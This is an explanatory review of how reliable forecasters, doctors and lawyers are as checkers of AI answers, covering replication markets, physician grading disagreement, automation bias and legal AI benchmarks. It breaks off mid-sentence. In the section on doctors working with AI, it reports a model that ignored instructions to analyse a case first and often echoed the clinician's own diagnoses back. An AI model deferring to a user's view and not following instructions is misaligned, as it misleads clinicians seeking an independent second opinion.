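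AI may be an unusually hard subject to forecast. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on about a million resolved questions from four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the crowds predicted, although the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. But Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) says that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it had solved one by November.

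### Betting on whether studies will replicate

Replication forecasts come closest to an audit of expert claims. Forecasters read about a published finding and predict whether another team will get the same result with new data. The studies here all tested claims by human researchers, not AI outputs.

*Predicting replicability* (2021) pooled four projects in which researchers traded on whether findings would replicate. If a price above 50% counts as a prediction of successful replication, the markets were right for 73% of the 103 findings.

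Laypeople have had mixed results in predicting which studies will replicate. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a psychology PhD read short, plain descriptions of 27 findings. Their predictions were right 59% of the time, or 67% when they were also told how strong the original evidence was. Experts had to write those descriptions. For *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid the need for experts by paying 405 online workers to read abstracts and methods sections from 89 psychology papers.

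People can follow an argument well enough to summarize it and still be unable to tell whether it is true. The workers took the job seriously. About 92% of their responses gave the correct number of participants in the study, and in two-thirds the worker reported having at least a general idea of the main finding. But the crowd's average forecast gave every paper a better than 50% chance of replicating, and only 36 of the 89 had replicated, so it was right 40% of the time. Its forecasts weren't significantly higher for the papers that replicated, so a stricter cut-off wouldn't have helped much.

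*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) compared beginners, mostly undergraduates, with more experienced people, mostly graduate students and researchers. Participants discussed each claim in small groups, then revised their forecasts privately. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports the newest large test, in which SCORE, a US-funded program on the credibility of social science, used both markets and structured discussions.

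| Forecasters | Findings tested | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, pooled markets | 103 | 73% |
| SCORE markets | 37 | 73% |
| SCORE discussion groups | 37 | 68% |
| Experienced people, COVID-19 claims | 29 | 61% |
| Beginners, COVID-19 claims | 29 | 69% |
| Laypeople with plain descriptions | 27 | 59% |
| Laypeople also told the strength of evidence | 27 | 67% |
| Laypeople with the papers' own text | 89 | 40% |

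The SCORE figures are medians across several methods of calculating the forecasts. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) instead gives the results of the best-performing methods, 76% and 78%.

The groups judged different findings, so the last column can't be used to rank them. The beginners' 69% is only slightly better than the 66% that someone would have scored by saying "yes" every time, since 19 of the 29 COVID-19 claims replicated. Beginners were more optimistic than experienced people, which helps when most claims hold up. Neither group's forecasts correlated more than weakly with the outcomes.

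Credentials don't guarantee good forecasts either. The same paper describes a study in which cancer researchers, who averaged about 90 publications each, predicted the results of five replications in mice. All five replications failed, and the researchers correctly predicted whether the effect would reappear only 30% of the time.

Small samples make all these comparisons uncertain. You need about 350 resolved questions per forecaster to reliably distinguish one who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time, if the two answer separate sets of questions. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found a moderate correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes, with a plausible range of 0.07 to 0.69. They concluded that repeating a study is much more informative than betting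 on whether it will replicate.

### Can machines predict replications?

SCORE also tested three automated systems, and the Center for Open Science reports that none was consistently effective. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* reports that the systems modestly matched the general spread of human forecasts but didn't distinguish findings that replicated from those that didn't.

Chakravorti and colleagues combined people with one such system in markets they ran in 2023. Its trading algorithms were trained on 402 earlier replications, using 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics and where it was published. The team concluded that the mixed markets generally matched or outperformed the algorithms alone.

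The prices are less encouraging. The algorithms predicted success for all 30 studies, and 17 replicated. On the 15 studies that also had a market with only people, the average Brier scores work out at 0.24 for people, 0.26 for the mixed markets and 0.26 for the algorithms, compared with 0.25 for predicting 50% every time.

Newer AI does much better on a related task than those algorithms, which are not language models. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave current models the published plans for economics studies, nearly all of them randomized trials, and had them forecast the size of each effect. The models had no web access, and the results came out after their training data ended.

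The newest model tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations on 862 questions from 21 papers. (A standard deviation measures how much people normally vary on the outcome, and an effect of 0.2 is usually considered small.) Guessing the average effect found in the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082. The models' stated uncertainty was also somewhat informative, because the effects for which they gave wider ranges were harder to predict. But Vivalt had no human forecasters to compare them with, so the study doesn't show whether economists would have done better or worse.

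### People against AI on world events

On ordinary forecasting questions, AI systems have improved very quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a regular comparison between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how far the bots were behind, in points per question:

| Season | Bots' deficit |
|---|---|
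| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer result was a statistical tie, but four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Pooling more bots did not help. A team of all 274 finished about 12 points behind the professionals, so the choice of bots mattered more than their number.

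Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. In the summer 2025 Cup, the best of Metaculus's own bots placed 37th of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* drew a similar conclusion from another test.

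AI forecasts are also far more convenient. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. For someone who wants a second opinion on an AI's prediction, the best available forecaster may now be another AI, which could make the same mistakes as the first.

### Which AI answers can people score?

Forecasters earn trust by answering many questions that later resolve. Most medical and legal answers never get a score. A patient who follows bad advice may recover anyway, and a badly drafted contract may never lead to a dispute. To use forecasting methods on an AI's answer, somebody first has to turn it into a question with a definite result:

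| AI's claim | Question that resolves | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| This drug lowers blood pressure | Will the planned trial report a drop of at least 5 points? | The trial's results |
| The tenant should win this case | Will the court rule for the tenant by June? | The ruling |
| These data show that training raised wages | Will another analyst reach the same conclusion from the same data? | A new analysis |
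| Leave two hours between the medicines | Will two pharmacists with the drug's label call this advice correct? | The pharmacists' verdict |

The trial and the ruling could take months or years, but a new analysis can be quick, especially if an AI does it. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), a language model reanalyzed the original data from 180 published studies. It produced a usable result for 169 and reached the original conclusion in 80% of those. Reanalysis checks whether a conclusion follows from the data, not whether it would hold up in new data. It requires the original data, which the SCORE team could get for only 24% of 600 papers.

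The pharmacists' verdict is the most useful option for everyday advice. A hospital could ask a crowd to forecast what pharmacists would say about 10,000 chatbot answers, then have the pharmacists review 200 chosen at random. If forecasters don't know which answers will be reviewed, they have a reason to take care over all of them. SCORE similarly collected forecasts for about 3,000 papers and used 37 replications to test them. But scoring forecasts against the pharmacists' reviews rewards people for predicting what the pharmacists say, even when the pharmacists are wrong.

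Writing forecasting questions that can be resolved is difficult. Vivalt's models extracted 14,103 possible questions from the plans for 39 papers, each with a specific treatment, outcome and group of people. Only 5,307 could be matched to a reported result, and the main analysis used 1,459, about one in ten of those extracted. These were formal studies in which researchers had described in advance what they would measure, which a patient asking a chatbot for advice has not done.

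Advice is also hard to judge because its effect depends on what would have happened otherwise. A forecaster can predict whether a patient taking rilpivirine and an antacid will still have the virus under control at the next blood test. But a bad result wouldn't prove the antacid was responsible, and a patient with a good result may just have been lucky. Alexander describes researchers who study such questions in a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Doctors can't do that with a patient, so they need trials that compare many people, and nobody will run a trial for most of the questions people ask a chatbot.

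## How reliable are doctors as checkers?

Doctors often disagree about whether an AI's medical answer is good enough, and they approve many AI drafts that contain mistakes. Pooling several doctors' separate judgments gives much more accurate results. It is less clear that a doctor still improves on the best AI models, because most studies used models that are now out of date.

### Why doctors disagree about AI answers

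HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well AI models answer health questions. Physicians judged whether a model's response met a criterion, such as asking for missing information or telling the user to get emergency care. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these pass-or-fail judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion.

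The physicians passed 77% of what they graded and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Two physicians who each passed 77% at random would still agree about 65% of the time, so the kappa is about 0.37. That is only "fair" on the scale Huang and colleagues used for the Beijing chatbot answers.

Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated how much of the variation in the grades came from each source:

| Source of variation | Share |
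|---|---|
| Which physician gave the grade | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else about the case | 81.8% |

The small figure for physicians means that few of them were consistently strict or lenient. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians who graded cases in their own specialty didn't agree noticeably more, though this was a weak test because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases they graded.

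The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between good and bad responses, on which physicians may agree completely. The published figures allow a rough split between the two. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the grades have a total variance of 0.18. Two different grades have a variance of 0.5 and two matching grades have none, so disagreement in 22% of pairs contributes 0.11. About 60% of the variation therefore comes from physicians giving different grades to the same case.

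HealthBench also has labels for the kind of uncertainty in each question, which physicians agreed on in a separate exercise. These labels cover 8,526 of the cases:

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement between physicians by 2.55, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. This may be because physicians can all agree that when the evidence is unsettled, a good response says so. But if a question leaves out whether a patient takes rilpivirine as a tablet or an injection, one physician may assume tablets and fail an answer about antacids that another would pass.

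The labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, which sounds negligible. But a factor can be a poor guide to individual cases and still matter a lot in total. If physicians had disagreed as rarely on the incomplete questions as on the clear ones, disagreement across the 8,526 cases would have dropped from about 19% to 13%. (This assumes that the missing information caused the extra disagreement, which the study can't prove.)

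These results suggest that panel organizers should spend less effort screening out harsh graders and more on what graders are shown. Someone could ask the patient for missing facts, or the panel could grade the answer separately for tablets and injections. Each answer also needs more than two graders. In HealthBench, 94% of cases had exactly two, so most disagreements were ties with no third grader to break them.

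A bigger panel helps most if doctors are inconsistent with themselves, because averaging removes that kind of noise. No physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice, so we don't know how much of the disagreement comes from this inconsistency, but it could be a lot. In research that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-examined a borderline breast biopsy repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If doctors instead have settled but different views about, say, how cautious an answer should be, a bigger panel only measures which view is more popular.

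### Mistakes that doctors let through

As with crowds, there is no split vote to warn anyone when every reviewer misses the same mistake.

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area went through 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each flawed draft. The average physician missed two-thirds of them, and only one dealt with all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

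A majority vote among these physicians would catch fewer errors than one physician working alone. If each has a one-in-three chance of catching an error, and they miss errors independently, a majority of three catches it only 26% of the time. If one objection is enough to stop a draft, three physicians catch the error 70% of the time, but they also raise more false alarms, since any of them can stop a good draft. In practice the catch rate would be lower than 70%, because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

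Four flawed drafts is a small sample, and the physicians knew that no real patient would read their replies. In real clinics, doctors seem less willing to accept AI drafts unedited. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in pilot programs, clinicians made little use of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. But these edits don't show that doctors catch medical errors, since a doctor can fix the tone of a message and still miss a wrong dose.

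Doctors also check the work of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British general practitioners (GPs) who use these scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, but 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less. About half thought the errors were too minor to affect patients. The survey covers only the errors that the GPs noticed.

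Omissions are especially hard to catch, as they are in Wikipedia's drug articles. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed clinical notes without the source document and caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions researchers had planted.

Human review can work very well when the reviewer has a definite standard to check the text against. *For the record*, a review of research on speech technology in healthcare, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those reviewers could compare the notes with what people said, but a doctor checking an AI's reply to a patient with a new symptom has no such record and has to work out what the reply should have been.

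### How wrong suggestions affect doctors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. The best-known medical experiment on it is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

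| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment is good evidence that bad advice can mislead even expert doctors, but its percentages don't measure how often this happens in a clinic.

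Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which had nine readers look for bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. With so few readers, the result may depend on who took part.

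An AI can also mislead doctors by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten readers from Britain's breast screening program. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. They seem to have treated the lack of a warning as a sign that the image was normal.

Part of the problem may be how physicians respond to advice in general. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. A panel would have the same weakness if its members read each other's opinions before forming their own.

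Two newer trials tested language models. In one, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026), 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI worked through six written cases. Some of them received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The incorrect suggestions lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it didn't prevent the drop in accuracy.

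Citations might seem like a better safeguard, because they give a doctor something to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but what physicians did with the AI's answer depended heavily on the citations:

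| | No citation seemed to support the AI | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept their own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

When a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong answer, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, though this is a small sample. Training doctors out of this habit would be hard, because following the citations was usually sensible. The AI was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians thought a citation supported its answer, and on 66% of the others.

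Automation bias does less damage when the AI is rarely wrong and doctors can easily check its suggestions. In a Swedish breast screening trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists. Cancers found between screenings, which would suggest missed cases, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76).

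Sánchez suggests that AI helps more in screening because a radiologist can quickly inspect a spot the AI has marked, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits with research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which found that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

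### Pooling doctors' diagnoses

If one doctor misses a lot, an obvious response is to ask several. Most of the evidence on this comes from doctors diagnosing written cases rather than checking AI outputs.

The Human Diagnosis Project is an online platform where doctors and medical students, mostly without contact with each other, practice on cases written by other users. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) combined the separate answers of up to nine users on each of 1,572 of these cases. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among its top three.

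| Who gave the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| One user, all cases | 62.5% |
| Two users, all cases | 75.0% |
| Nine users, all cases | 85.6% |
| One specialist, cases in the specialist's own field | 66.3% |
| Two non-specialists, the same kind of cases | 77.7% |
| Nine non-specialists, the same kind of cases | 85.5% |

To combine the lists, Barnett and colleagues gave each user's first choice 1 point, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, and added up the points. Suppose three doctors see a breathless patient. Their first choices are pneumonia, heart failure and asthma, but all three put a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) second. The embolism gets 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 points and each of the others gets 1, so the embolism ranks first for the group even though no doctor put it first. A vote on first choices alone would have left it out.

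Groups of nine beat individuals by 19.7 percentage points even when each user contributed a single diagnosis and the group could give only one answer. This limit matters because counting the top three diagnoses could favor groups, since some individuals name only one or two.

Specialists gained surprisingly little from their specialty. They scored 66.3% on cases in their own field, while users from other fields scored 63.9%. There were only 54 specialists, so the true gap could be larger. The written cases also included test results, so they didn't measure how well specialists choose which tests to order.

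Pooling doctors' diagnoses can raise average accuracy without helping every patient. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, simulated groups of three to nine British GPs by combining diagnoses that the GPs had made separately. Choosing the group's most common diagnosis raised average accuracy, both for written cases and for patients played by actors. But when the GPs had no computer support, groups were less accurate than a single GP for 5 of the 12 actors. These were generally the harder cases, and groups did especially badly when many GPs favored the same wrong diagnosis, as expected from Condorcet's theorem.

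There was also no simple way to pick out the best doctor in a group. Going with the most experienced GP's diagnosis made groups less accurate than the average GP. Going with the most confident GP's diagnosis helped a little on the written cases but not with the actors.

### Mixing doctors with AI models

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) added AI models to groups of physicians from the same platform. It used 2,133 cases, 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians, and lists from five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A program combined the lists using a similar points system that also gave more weight to more accurate sources. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models.

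Four of the five models beat the average physician, but adding a single physician improved all five because physicians and models made different mistakes. Depending on the model, 34% to 54% of its lists lacked the correct diagnosis. In those cases, an individual physician had included it 30% to 38% of the time, and a group of five physicians 55% to 65% of the time.

A diagnosis can be wrong in thousands of ways, so two sources that reason differently rarely make the same mistake. Combining their lists scatters the points for wrong diagnoses, while the points for the right one accumulate. Adding a second model works less well because models resemble each other. The five models agreed with one another more than they agreed with physicians, and the difference was especially large when both answers being compared were wrong.

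The best model gained the least from adding physicians, so the result may not apply to newer models. The platform's editors chose the cases partly for their teaching value, which may have excluded the most routine ones. Zöller and colleagues therefore describe the improvement as an upper bound on what a clinic could expect.

The physicians and models in that study never saw each other's answers. In practice, a doctor usually reads the AI's answer before deciding, so the doctor's mistakes are no longer independent of the AI's. Sánchez reviews a trial of this arrangement in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

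Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether a better way for clinicians and AI to work together would help. They had 70 US clinicians use a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its assessment with the clinician's and comment on where they differed. Some clinicians saw the AI's opinion first, and others gave their own first. Physicians who didn't know the source of each answer scored it on the diagnoses, the evidence for them and the next steps.

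| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Clinicians who answered before the AI | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% or 90% |

The paper gives 87% for the AI alone in its results section but 90% in its abstract. Clinicians clearly did better with the AI's help, but there is no sign that the teams did better than the AI alone. The difference between the AI and the teams could be due to chance, partly because the AI's score came from only 30 answers. A 2026 meta-analysis that Amoei and colleagues cite similarly found that teams didn't reliably do better than their better member alone.

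The trial also found that the clinicians and the AI influenced each other. The AI was told to analyze each case before considering the clinician's answer, but it didn't do so consistently. Amoei and colleagues report that in a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and only 3% when it answered first. A doctor who asks an AI for a second opinion may therefore get their own opinion back. The simplest way to avoid this is to give the AI the case without the doctor's answer.

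### Do doctors still improve on current models?

The AI alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, based on counts published by Chanda and colleagues. It ran on Llama 4 Scout, a much weaker model than today's best. The physicians were right in 82.6% after seeing its answers, so they would have done better on average by always accepting them.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
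| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

The physicians avoided 31 of the AI's 92 mistakes (34%) but gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right (10%). Whether a doctor with the final say improves on an AI depends on those two rates and on how often the AI is right:

gain = (share AI gets wrong × 34%) − (share AI gets right × 10%)

At these rates, the physicians would make an AI's answers more accurate overall only if the AI was right less than about 76% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, they would correct its mistakes in 1.7% of cases and introduce new ones in about 10%.

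The rates would probably change with a better model. Doctors who knew that an AI was right 95% of the time would overrule it less often, but they might also stop looking for its mistakes. The mistakes that remained could be on cases that doctors find hard too. Amoei and colleagues cite evidence from mammography that lesions difficult for radiologists are often difficult for AI. None of the studies that combined physicians with AI used the best models of late 2026, so the balance for those models is unknown.

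Giving doctors a different role might avoid some of the harm. Amoei and colleagues propose that the doctor record a judgment before seeing the AI's, and that a second, independent doctor look at the case if the two disagree. The first doctor can then flag a possible error but can't replace a right answer with a wrong one. Zöller and colleagues similarly suggest adding more doctors only when the first doctor disagrees with a group of models or has low confidence.

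Amoei and colleagues also want hospitals, before adopting an AI, to measure how often it and their doctors are wrong on the same cases. In a made-up example, the doctor is wrong in 9.5% of cases, the AI in 7.5% and both in 1.5%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases, so they share about twice as many mistakes as chance would produce. Even so, adding the doctor could cut the error rate from the AI's 7.5% to 1.5%, but only if someone could always tell which of the two was right.

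Measuring the overlap precisely takes many cases. One possible rule from Amoei and colleagues is to reject an AI if shared mistakes are more than 1.2 times as common as they would be by chance. If the sample is too small to tell, the hospital would have to check more cases or limit where it uses the AI. At the error rates in the example, a doctor and an AI whose mistakes were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts settle the right answer for that many cases every time the maker updates the AI.

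These comparisons probably understate what doctors can add, because the researchers gave the doctors and the AI the same written information. On the Human Diagnosis Project, editors confirmed that each case contained enough information to support the right diagnosis. Real patients leave things out, and the HealthBench results suggest that missing information is a major reason why doctors disagree about AI answers. A doctor can ask for what is missing, such as whether the "antacid" is really omeprazole. None of the trials that compared doctors with an AI working alone measured how much such questions help.

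## How reliable are lawyers and courts as checkers?

Lawyers agree fairly well on whether an AI's legal answer uses its sources correctly, but they often disagree about whether a piece of legal work is good. Opposing lawyers in a lawsuit also check each other's work, because each side gains from finding the other's mistakes.

### What is there to check?

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether the landlord can keep a deposit. The chatbot says no and cites a court decision. Checking that answer involves four questions:

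| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Look it up in a database of court decisions |
| Does it say what the chatbot claims? | Read the decision |
| Is it still good law? | Find out whether a later ruling or statute changed the rule |
| Is the argument sound? | Compare the case with the tenant's own situation and weigh the landlord's best reply |

Looking up a case takes a minute and requires no legal training. Reading one takes more skill, because a decision also describes what the parties argued and what a lower court said, and a hurried reader can mistake either for the ruling. To find out whether a case is still good law, lawyers use services that flag overruled decisions, but the flag may concern a different part of the case from the one being cited. Lawyers can't use a database to determine whether an argument is sound.

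An answer can pass one of these checks and fail the next. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware lawyer who removed invented quotation marks from a brief but left in the false statements about the law. Anyone checking only the quotations would have found nothing wrong. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a court rule requiring verification that the legal authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited", but a brief can meet that requirement and still make a bad argument.

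### Legal research tools in 2024

In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three commercial tools that search a legal library before answering (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024). LexisNexis had advertised its tool's linked citations as "hallucination-free". The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and used their own legal expertise to grade the answers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They graded refusals as incomplete, along with correct answers that cited no source.

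| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool attributed a rule to the US Supreme Court that the court had rejected in the cited case. Lexis+ AI presented an earlier California ruling as good law and, as support, linked to the decision that had overturned it.

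To test the grading, a fourth person regraded 48 of the answers using only the written instructions. The new label matched the original on 41 of them (85.4%), for a kappa of 0.77. This is good agreement, though on a small sample, and shows that people with legal training can apply a clear definition of a hallucination consistently. The error rates are now out of date, because LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test and the models behind such products have changed several times since.

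### AI against lawyers

In more recent comparisons, AI often does better than lawyers. In a Vals AI study, AI tools averaged 80% for accuracy on legal research questions and lawyers averaged 71% (Legal Cheek, 2025). The AI tools did better on 150 of the 200 questions, according to Lawyers Weekly, but lawyers did better on four of the ten question types, especially those that required judgment or involved the law of several jurisdictions.

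People and AI also made different mistakes in a contract-drafting test that LawNext (2025) described. One lawyer wrote a penalty as 9% instead of 10%, a figure every AI tool got right. But only the lawyer copied a company's full details from a screenshot.

Law professors seem to prefer AI answers too. In Stanford's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026), 16 professors wrote 40 questions that contract-law students might ask, answered them, and compared answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's 75% of the time. They also flagged 3.5% of the AI's answers as potentially harmful to students' learning, compared with 12% of their colleagues'. The researchers had matched the AI's answers to the human ones in length and structure, so the professors weren't just choosing longer answers.

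AI companies also report results like these for their own products. Thomson Reuters (2026) had experienced attorneys review its CoCounsel Legal tool on 50 complex tasks, and they judged its work stronger than the expert-written reference answer on nearly 40% of them. Thomson Reuters has a commercial interest in this result, but if it is correct, the reference answers on those tasks were too weak to grade the AI against.

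An AI's answer isn't necessarily safe to rely on just because people prefer it. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a much stricter test, with 413 questions written by practicing US attorneys. Each question had an average of about nine criteria, such as naming a particular statute or reaching the right conclusion. An answer passed only if it met all of them and its sources checked out. The best of the 13 models, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85% of the available credit but passed on only 42.9% of the questions. Newer models have come out since. The main results don't include lawyers' answers, so a lawyer might also have failed most of the questions.

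Most failures came from leaving out something the answer needed, the kind of error that Wikipedia's editors and doctors also tend to miss. Invented cases were a smaller problem. Only 4.3% of the answers met every criterion but failed because of a bad link or a source that wasn't what the model claimed. On average, the models passed 20.4% of the questions that required them to reconcile several authorities that might conflict, compared with 29.9% of the others.

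### How often do lawyers agree?

GPT-5.4 graded the answers in Legal Research Bench. To check its grading, three attorneys separately graded 341 criteria from 45 AI answers, and pairs of attorneys agreed on 83.4% of them. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of the three on 87.4%, which Drozdov and colleagues present as better than the human baseline. But Nagl (2026) points out in *SoK*, a review of research on grading legal answers, that agreement with a majority is not comparable to agreement between pairs. If pairs of attorneys agreed on 83.4% of the criteria, the three must have split on about 25% of them, so each attorney matched the majority about 92% of the time on average. That figure is biased in the attorneys' favor because each attorney's own grade counts toward the majority, as in the lung ultrasound study.

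The benchmark also included only questions with an answer objective enough for attorneys to agree on, which made agreement easier than in most legal work. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at less clear-cut tasks, such as drafting counterarguments or advising a client on a merger. An AI wrote each piece of work at three levels of quality, and 51 lawyers either chose the better of two versions or scored each version against a checklist.

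Older evidence comes from discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit or investigation when a party must hand over relevant documents. In *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010) had two new teams separately review 5,000 documents that lawyers had already reviewed for the US Justice Department. These were ordinary company documents, not AI outputs.

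| What people judged | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a research tool's answer was accurate, incomplete or hallucinated | 85% | 37% |
| Whether an AI answer met one specific criterion | 83% | 53% |
| Which of two AI-written pieces of legal work was better | 66% | 50% |
| Whether a document was relevant | 70% | 61% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The 66% is how often a lawyer agreed with the majority of the others, and the lawyers had usually seen different versions of the work at each level. Still, agreement was clearly highest when people had a specific question and a source to check.

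The 70% agreement in document review overstates how consistent the teams were, because most of the documents were irrelevant and easy to agree on. Of the documents that at least one team called relevant, both teams chose only 28%. Agreement with the original lawyers was no better, since each new team found only about half of the documents those lawyers had marked as relevant.

This makes a single lawyer a poor reference standard. A reviewer who judged all 5,000 documents perfectly would match only one of the two teams whenever they disagreed, so the reviewer's average agreement with the teams could not be higher than 85%. An AI that scored 85% against one lawyer's decisions might have made no mistakes or hundreds.

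### Would more lawyers help?

Averaging several lawyers' grades removes much of the inconsistency. Nagl describes a 1968 study in which 17 law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would mean that differences in grades came entirely from the essays and not from the graders. The average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96, which is what the standard formula predicts if r is the reliability of one grader and n is the number of graders:

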